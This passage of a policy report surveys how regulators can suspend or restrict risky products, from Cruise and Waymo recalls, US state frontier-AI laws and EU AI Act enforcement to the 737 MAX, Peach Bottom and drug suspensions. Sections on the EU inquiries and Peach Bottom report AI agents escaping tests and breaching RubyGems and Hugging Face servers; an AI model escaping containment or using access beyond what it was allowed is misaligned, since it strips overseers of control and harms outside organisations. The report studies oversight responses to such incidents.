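The recall clearly resulted from the crash, and the fines from the concealment. The suspension is harder to attribute to either one because the DMV relied on both. Cruise's cars kept driving for three weeks after the crash. The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended the permits 11 days later. From the video, officials learned of a dangerous flaw and that Cruise had not told them about it.

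Cruise might have been suspended even if it had been candid, since the finding that its cars were unsafe could have supported a suspension by itself. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that Cruise could have avoided it by being candid, but the firm did not interview any regulators. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it would probably still have had to recall its software, and might have had to stop driving until it had an update. The concealment made a quick return much less likely, because the DMV could no longer take the company's word that it had solved the problem.

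It is also unclear how much the suspension contributed to the end of the business. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and nine other people, including senior leaders, left in December 2023. A year later GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis, citing the time and money needed and an increasingly competitive market, but not mentioning the suspension. Losing more than a year of driverless service in California must have made it harder to compete, but GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by quitting and might have done so anyway. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) gives as one reason that Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads.

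### Recalls delivered by software update

A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners and provide a free remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The remedy for driving software is usually an update. Cruise sent one over the air to the test cars that had human supervisors, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

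Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has recalled its software several times. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because the software could fail to recognize construction zones and closed ramps on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The problem recurred in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from all of California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

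Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city it serves, although California's order does not apply elsewhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). About a week later, it filed two more recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had reportedly already fixed the hand-signal problem with an update but was still working on the lane problem (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

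The contrast with Cruise suggests that candor can lead to a lighter penalty. The DMV's stated reasons for restricting Waymo do not include concealment, and Waymo lost access to freeways while its cars kept operating on city streets. However, the two cases also differ in the harm done, since Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Highway 101 incidents (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

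Waymo's experience also shows a weakness of recalls, which depend on the company's repair working. When Waymo's first repair apparently failed, California could still restrict the company's permit. A chatbot developer can update its model as easily as Waymo updates a car, but no US agency issues chatbot developers a permit that it could restrict if the update failed.

### The state laws on frontier models

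California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. None requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model, so the states have no approval to suspend. The laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further, but Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature weakened it before it took effect.

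| | California's SB 53 | RAISE as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | RAISE after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, do not punish whistleblowers | Write a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on release | None | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
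| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | Did not take effect in this form | January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover before anything goes wrong that a company is ignoring its own safety plan. California and New York would more likely learn this from a whistleblower or after an incident.

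The full duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a company must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It must not make materially false statements about those risks. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

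SB 53 can indirectly restrict a release, because a company must follow its published framework. If the framework says the company will not release a model that could help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards work, releasing it before then could violate the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty would also be small for a company with billions in revenue. The law would be much more useful against a company that hid information, as Cruise did, than against one that openly accepted a risk.

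### How New York dropped its ban on risky releases

The original RAISE Act would have banned releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a chemical or biological weapon or a model committing crimes with little human involvement. Besides seeking penalties, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to stop a release, but the state would have had to prove the risk first.

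Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text modeled on California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Hochul argued that matching California would give the country's leading technology states a common standard. Companies had complained that nobody could tell in advance which risks were unreasonable, and that developers could not foresee everything their users would do.

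The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, because a developer would have had to guess how a judge would weigh a disaster that had never happened. But negligence law already requires companies to judge reasonable risk, and the threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion would have excluded most misuse. Supporters of the ban could also argue that a company can fully comply with a disclosure law and still release a dangerous model. California had already debated a similar ban in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

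### What state attorneys general can do

State attorneys general can act against AI companies without an AI-specific law. Every state has a consumer protection law, often modeled on the FTC Act, and the attorney general can generally ask a court for an injunction against a company that violates it.

California's Unfair Competition Law is one of the broadest state consumer protection laws. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the word "unlawful" allows the state to use it against a business that breaks almost any other law. The attorney general does not have to show that a customer lost money. Penalties run up to $2,500 per violation and, unlike those under Section 5 of the FTC Act, apply to a first offense. If the state seeks a preliminary injunction and shows that it will probably win the case, California courts can presume that the harm to the public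 outweighs the harm to the company. The company then has to prove otherwise to avoid the injunction.

On January 14, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into Elon Musk's company xAI after users had been getting its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing such images. The letter cited the Unfair Competition Law and state laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, and gave the company five days to explain what it was doing.

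A letter of this kind is a threat to sue and has no binding force. Bonta's effect is also hard to judge, because xAI had announced new limits on editing pictures of real people the day he opened the investigation, and foreign governments had already begun blocking Grok. If the case had gone to court, a judge would most likely have ordered xAI to stop producing the illegal images and left the rest of the chatbot alone. xAI might have had to switch off image editing altogether if it could not filter requests reliably.

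Utah, Texas and Arkansas have also brought ordinary deception claims against Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, over its My AI chatbot. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the states' complaints, which allege that Snap called the chatbot safe and suitable for young people. According to the complaints, the chatbot gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent and suggested ways for a 13-year-old to have sex with an adult.

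The FTC had also referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department, though the complaint is not public. Ferguson, not yet the FTC's chairman, dissented and said the complaint relied on a misreading of Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. State officials can therefore pursue a company even when federal officials consider the legal theory unlawful, but the company can raise the same objections in state court.

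### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Congress can override, or preempt, state law by statute. But on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a larger bill of a 10-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. An attempt to add the moratorium to a defense spending bill also failed.

In December 2025 President Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and asked the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws. It also called for a proposal to Congress that should leave state child safety laws in place, which would leave room for cases like the one against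 Grok.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these steps matter only if a court, an agency with the necessary authority or Congress acts on them. The FTC published its proposed statement on AI accuracy on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. In it, the FTC argues that a state law conflicts with the FTC Act if the law forces an AI company to deceive consumers. The administration's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, made companies build bias into their models. Colorado had repealed and replaced that law before the statement appeared.

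Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, finds the legal argument weak. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the agency has to show a conflict. A company could have obeyed both Colorado's original law and the FTC Act by telling customers how it had adjusted its model. The agency's remaining argument is that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted, but the Supreme Court has narrowed that theory. The statement says only that federal law overrides state law "to the extent it conflicts" and does not identify a conflicting state law.

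Moriarty criticizes the administration, but the point about obeying both laws looks sound. It applies even more clearly to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since publishing an honest safety plan does not deceive anyone. The task force could still bring other constitutional claims, and the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing stricter laws. But as of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override, and a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the executive order would still risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

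## What can regulators outside the United States order?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand that a developer restrict a frontier model or take it off the market in all 27 member countries. New York dropped a similar power from the RAISE Act. The Commission has not yet used its power. The foreign orders that have interrupted AI services so far came from national authorities using older laws on privacy and online content. One authority issued its order two days after asking its first questions.

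### The EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's AI Office could enforce them.

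An inquiry normally begins with a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The company can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The request must again include reasons and a deadline.

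The Commission can then request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- compliance with the act's basic duties, such as documenting the model
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies customers already have. A company can avoid a request from the Commission by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the case, much as a US agency does with a consent order.

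The text does not strictly require the Commission to take these steps in order. It must evaluate a model before requesting measures against a systemic risk, but it can request a withdrawal, the harshest measure, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence to justify a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

Developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. An authority must state its grounds and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, but it can act first in an emergency.

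Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer breaks the act's rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to withdraw one. The Commission has to prove only negligence, not recklessness. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

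These articles do not let the Commission switch a model off itself. If a developer refused to withdraw a model, the Commission's main recourse under the act would be a fine.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is still at the first step. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had sent its first formal requests, asking developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. On October 14, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's escapes. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

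Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether any EU-based organizations were victims. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

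OpenAI may face greater legal risk over an earlier incident. In May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the act required. A missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, although the company could argue that the act did not apply to the test. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, which Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers reportable.

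### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

The companies' best defense is Article 2(8) of the act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to call an escape putting an agent into service. The act's definition of putting into service also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", which does not obviously cover a test run in California.

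Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official, replying to Euronews, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing. But the official said the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the breach to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

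That policy is sensible, but it is hard to find in the text. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines this as testing a system outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about it, and OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep their models inside one.

A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Even the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face may not qualify. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption narrowly, so that a model used partly to develop products falls outside it. Pistillo also draws on the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research as work under controlled conditions. A test that reaches another company's servers would be hard to classify as research by that standard.

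Pistillo thinks that testing a model before its internal use is arguably exempt under Article 2(8). The line between internal use and testing therefore matters a great deal, but the act does not draw it clearly. Andrš (2026) titled a Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warning companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the law.

The Commission may have a stronger argument about the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. If a company repeatedly failed to contain its agents, the Commission could ask whether the company's risk assessments for its commercial models were adequate. Both companies also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them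 to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. With this approach, the Commission would not have to prove that an escape put an unreleased model on the market, but it would still have to connect the escape to a failing in a model that the act covers.

A company could also argue that the Commission cannot lawfully fine it for the escapes because they occurred before August 2, when the Commission gained its power to fine. The Commission could respond that the duties already existed, and that it can punish any failings that continued after that date anyway.

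Even if the Commission wins these arguments, withdrawing a model from the market would do little if nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggests that regulators specify other measures they could require, such as cutting off models' internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Cutting off access would address the cause of the escapes more directly than a market ban.

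### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Before the AI Act existed, European regulators stopped chatbots under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot serve people without processing their data, so a ban on processing can work as a suspension order. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, first used this power against a chatbot, the companion app Replika, in February 2023.

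On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software fault had exposed the titles of some ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also found that ChatGPT's answers about people could be inaccurate.

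OpenAI itself blocked access from Italy. In April the Garante listed conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a clearer privacy notice, give a valid legal basis for training on personal data, and let people object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to ask users their ages and later introduce a proper age-check system.

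ChatGPT returned on April 28, after about four weeks. OpenAI had added the notice, an objection form and an age question. It said it could not yet correct the model's false statements about a person, so it offered to erase the information instead. The Garante let the service resume without requiring OpenAI to retrain or delete the model.

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The annulment did not undo the changes OpenAI had already made to the service in response to the 2023 order.

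The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. On January 28, 2025, it asked the company what data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found the answer completely insufficient and on January 30 ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

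The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had downloaded it could often continue using it. DeepSeek had also published its model weights, which the order could not recall. DeepSeek later cooperated more with the Italian competition authority in a narrower case, which the authority closed in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

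Italy could act alone against both companies because neither then had an establishment in the EU. When a company has one, the GDPR normally puts that country's data protection authority in charge. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over its European service in February 2024, so a similar case against OpenAI would now usually go to the Irish authority. Another country's authority can act alone in an emergency, but its measures can last at most three months.

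### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia used online content controls in response to the sexualized images that California's attorney general also investigated. On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot. Its communications ministry relied on rules that require online services to keep prohibited content off their platforms.

Malaysia's communications regulator followed on January 11. It had sent formal notices to xAI and its social network, X, and said their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse and did not address the risks in Grok's design. Authorities in both countries restricted access at the network level, so they did not need the company to shut anything down. However, users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and some could still reach Grok through X.

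On January 23, Malaysia lifted its block on Grok, saying that X had added the required safeguards. After X sent a letter describing its measures, Indonesia conditionally restored access on February 1 and warned that it could block Grok again.

| Case | Legal basis | How quickly it came | How long it lasted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy law | 10 days after the data leak | About 4 weeks | Privacy notice, objection form, age question |
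| DeepSeek in Italy | Privacy law | 2 days after the first questions | No end date set | No announced change in response to the order |
| Grok in Indonesia | Online content rules | Within days of a public warning | About 3 weeks | Limits on editing pictures of real people |
| Grok in Malaysia | Communications law | 8 days after a public warning | 12 days | The same limits |

All four orders came much faster than anything under the AI Act, partly because the authorities could act first and hear objections later. The problems were also easier to prove. Anyone can see a missing age check or an illegal picture, while showing that a model poses a systemic risk may take months of testing. The drawback was that millions of people lost a service before the company had a full hearing.

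The Garante's orders worked best when the company wanted to return and could fix a specific problem. OpenAI met enough of the conditions to return within weeks. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and the Garante had no comparable way to make it negotiate.

### Can one market change a global model?

A developer facing a foreign order can leave the market, make a separate version for that market, or change the product everywhere. A worldwide change is most likely when the market is valuable and separate versions are expensive to maintain. Scholars call it the Brussels effect when companies adopt EU rules worldwide.

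Developers can often offer different versions of a chatbot in different countries at little expense. They can show an age question only to Italians, or filter certain images only in countries that prohibit them, without changing the underlying model. On January 14, xAI said that Grok on X would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of similar images where the law forbids them. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia probably contributed to the worldwide change, but Britain, the EU and California were also pressing xAI at the time.

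OpenAI's response to Italy also combined worldwide and European changes. During the suspension, it gave users worldwide a way to keep their conversations out of training, but it designed the objection form for Europeans. Neither measure changed what the existing model could do.

A developer cannot contain an agent for European customers only, so if the Commission secured a binding commitment to better containment during testing, people everywhere would benefit. The Commission also has more leverage than Indonesia or Malaysia, because the EU is a much larger market and the fines depend on worldwide turnover. But a developer could respond by releasing its newest models later in Europe, or not at all, while continuing to test them in California. The Commission could stop those tests only by persuading the company or the US government.

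## How have regulators stopped aircraft, reactors and medicines?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines have an easier task than the European Commission would have with AI, because companies need their permission before they can sell or operate these products. The Commission would have to build a case against an AI model already on the market. In an emergency, a US regulator can suspend that permission on incomplete evidence and hear the company's objections later. The company then usually has to show it has fixed the problem before it can start again.

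### The 737 MAX

An airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design, and the manufacturer has to show that the design meets detailed safety standards. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the smallest version of Boeing's 737 MAX after almost a decade of review.

If an approved airplane turns out to be dangerous, the FAA can ground it with an emergency order. The agency's administrator must find that an emergency affecting air safety requires immediate action. The order takes effect without a hearing, and anyone with a substantial interest in it has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. An airline that flies the plane anyway can lose its operating certificate.

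Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, one on a Lion Air flight off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and the other on an Ethiopian Airlines flight near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. In both, faulty sensor data caused an automated flight control system to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA grounded every MAX in the country on March 13, before investigators had established that cause. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), based the grounding on wreckage and newly refined satellite data that raised "the possibility of a shared cause". Planes already in the air could land but not take off again, though airlines could get permits to move empty ones for storage or repair.

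By the time the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, the EU's aviation regulator and at least 42 other countries had already acted, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) noted that the FAA had kept reaffirming that the plane was safe. In December 2018, the agency's own analysts had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It could say that it was waiting for evidence linking the two crashes, but the case also suggests that a regulator may hesitate to stop a product it approved, even when it has ample power to do so.

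The approval process had also failed. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had misled the FAA about the flight control software. A regulator can miss the most dangerous part of a product if it relies on the company's description.

The MAX's 20-month grounding was the longest of any jetliner in US history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes the review that took place before the plane returned to service. Reviewers identified seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the software to use both of the plane's flight control computers at once, and the FAA tested how the new version handled failures. The agency also audited how Boeing had written the software and observed crews from four airlines using it. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate the new pilot training.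 FAA administrator Steve Dickson then took the training and flew the plane for two hours.

The FAA lifted the emergency order on November 18, 2020, but replaced it with a permanent rule that had been open to public comment. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) required repairs to each existing US plane before it could fly again and required airlines to train their pilots. Inspectors also examined every newly built MAX individually.

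### The limit on Boeing's production

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day and began letting them return to service about three weeks later, after inspections.

The panel had come loose because of poor work at the factory, so inspecting the existing planes could not solve the whole problem. The FAA therefore also limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month and increased its oversight of the company's facilities (FLYING, *Boeing Allowed to Increase 737 Max Production*). It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). Boeing then tested its system at a rate of 47 planes a month, and in May 2026 the FAA supported an increase to that level (AviationPros).

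The production limit capped the growth of one product. It let Boeing keep selling planes while giving it a strong financial reason to improve its factories. Bank regulators have imposed a similar limit on a whole company. An AI regulator could limit how many customers may use a new agent until the developer shows that it can monitor existing customers. This would be much less disruptive than a deployment ban, but it would make little sense if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

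### Peach Bottom

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down a power plant because its operators were sleeping on the job. This is the closest US precedent for stopping a company for recklessness alone, because the operators' behavior had not caused an accident.

The NRC received a tip about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on March 24. An investigator interviewed people throughout the weekend, according to a letter from Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations. On March 31, Stello ordered Philadelphia Electric, the utility that ran the plant, to shut down one reactor within 36 hours. The other was already offline for refueling.

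According to early findings summarized in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. Plant managers "either knew and condoned" this or should have known about it. An NRC official testified that three of the four reactor operators had once been asleep at the same time as their supervisor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. Operators had also played video games in the control room.

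The NRC could act because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would operate safely. It did not have to decide whether the managers had been reckless or merely negligent, or show that an accident was likely. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018) quotes the order, in which Stello concluded that continued operation was an immediate threat to public health and safety.

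Milder measures had already failed. An NRC inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. A year later the agency proposed a fine for a series of operator errors and wrote to the utility's chief executive about the staff's complacency, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The utility had paid $485,000 in penalties since 1970. This history made the shutdown easier to justify because the managers had been warned.

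Under the current rule, the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation is willful. The company can then demand a hearing and ask a presiding officer to lift the order early, but it must present evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must then persuade the officer that there is adequate evidence for the order. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) defines adequate evidence as reliable and substantial, but less than the agency would need to show that its account is more likely than not true. The officer cannot suspend the order while considering the challenge.

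Willfulness is a separate ground, so the NRC can act immediately against a deliberate violation without showing immediate danger. The agency has been more cautious about punishing individuals. In 2015 it dropped a plan to penalize people for "deliberate ignorance", which is close to recklessness, because it agreed with critics that the standard was too subjective to apply easily.

### What Peach Bottom had to do to restart

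The utility submitted its first recovery plan in August 1987. The NRC objected that the plan did not address the company's inability to find and correct its own problems. An industry safety group found a later version "insufficient to bring about the necessary change", according to answers that NRC chairman Zech (1988) sent to the Senate. The NRC accepted a revised plan in October 1988.

By then the conditions for restarting went far beyond keeping operators awake. In April 1988 the plant had about 3,200 unfinished maintenance tasks on safety-related equipment, which the utility planned to complete before asking to restart. The utility also gave operators less comfortable chairs and replaced managers from the control room up to the chief executive's office. About half the new managers came from outside the company, according to a memorandum filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions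 Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988).

The NRC voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The shutdown had cost the utility about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That was roughly 200 times the fine. One reactor returned to service in May 1989 and the other in December, more than two and a half years after the order.

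In 1987 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no guidelines for utilities on which problems were serious enough to justify a shutdown. The NRC also had no written criteria for restarting a plant. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), the GAO nevertheless judged that the NRC had acted reasonably, with steps that included inspections, independent reviews and nine public meetings. The NRC adopted restart guidelines in March 1990.

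Such discretion can produce uneven results. In 2007 a guard filmed colleagues sleeping at Peach Bottom, and Lochbaum reports that the NRC neither shut the plant nor fined anyone. He considers this essentially the same as the earlier case of sleeping operators, because managers tolerated the sleeping in both. That seems too strong, since a sleeping operator may miss a problem with the reactor, while the guards were in reserve in case of an attack. Still, it is surprising that the NRC's response fell from a two-year shutdown to a poor rating.

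As at Peach Bottom, people responsible for safety apparently tolerated a warning sign when OpenAI decided on June 27, 2026, to continue a test after a monitoring alert. If OpenAI had needed a license to run such tests, a regulator could have suspended the license without waiting for the agents to break into Hugging Face. However, Peach Bottom's operators were violating clear rules about their duties. Without equally clear rules about containing and monitoring AI agents, a regulator would have to guess which alerts a careful company would have taken seriously.

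### Stopping a drug trial

Medicine regulators can intervene before there is a product to sell. In the United States, a company must generally send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and it must show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it.

The FDA can stop research with a clinical hold, which delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the grounds include an "unreasonable and significant risk" to patients, unqualified researchers and misleading information about the drug. The agency can also impose a hold if the company has not provided enough information to assess the risks, so it does not have to prove that a poorly understood drug is dangerous. FDA guidance also allows a hold if there is credible evidence that an investigator seriously violated the rules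 and endangered patients.

The FDA can put a drug trial on hold by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. It normally tries to resolve the matter with the company first, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. During the hold, no new patients can receive the drug, and existing patients usually have to stop taking it. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to review the response, and the trial cannot resume until the agency allows it.

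The clinical hold is the closest medical equivalent of an order to pause AI training. It would also be a better model than a sales ban for responding to the summer's escapes, because they happened during tests.

### Phenformin

The FDA cannot order a recall of most ordinary drugs. It can only ask the company to recall them, seek a court order or begin the slow process of withdrawing approval. It can order recalls of medical devices and of biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies.

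The one faster route is for the secretary of health to suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". The manufacturer then gets an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot legally delegate this decision to the FDA.

Officials first used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a buildup of acid in the blood. About half the patients with this condition died. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended removing the drug in October 1976, and a consumer group, the Health Research Group, petitioned for an emergency suspension the following April. The secretary, Joseph Califano, issued the order on July 25 and gave the companies 90 days to end general sales.

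Califano relied on FDA estimates that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month. The ordinary withdrawal process could have taken another 6 to 12 months. He also considered whether patients had other treatments and whether the drug was likely to come off the market anyway. The manufacturers argued that new warning labels would reduce the danger, but he concluded that they would not work quickly enough.

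Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug available. They argued that there could be no emergency because much of the evidence was years old. In his *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. He held that an imminent hazard does not have to be a sudden crisis, and that it was enough if serious harm was likely before the ordinary process ended. He also held that disagreement among experts about the risk did not make the secretary's decision arbitrary. He approved the 90-day delay and an exception for the few patients who needed the drug.

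This standard is fairly generous to the government, and a similar law for AI could let officials act before they fully understood a danger. But they may be reluctant to use that power. In the 1980s the Health Research Group asked for a ban on two anti-inflammatory drugs, but Secretary Margaret Heckler chose new warning labels instead, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

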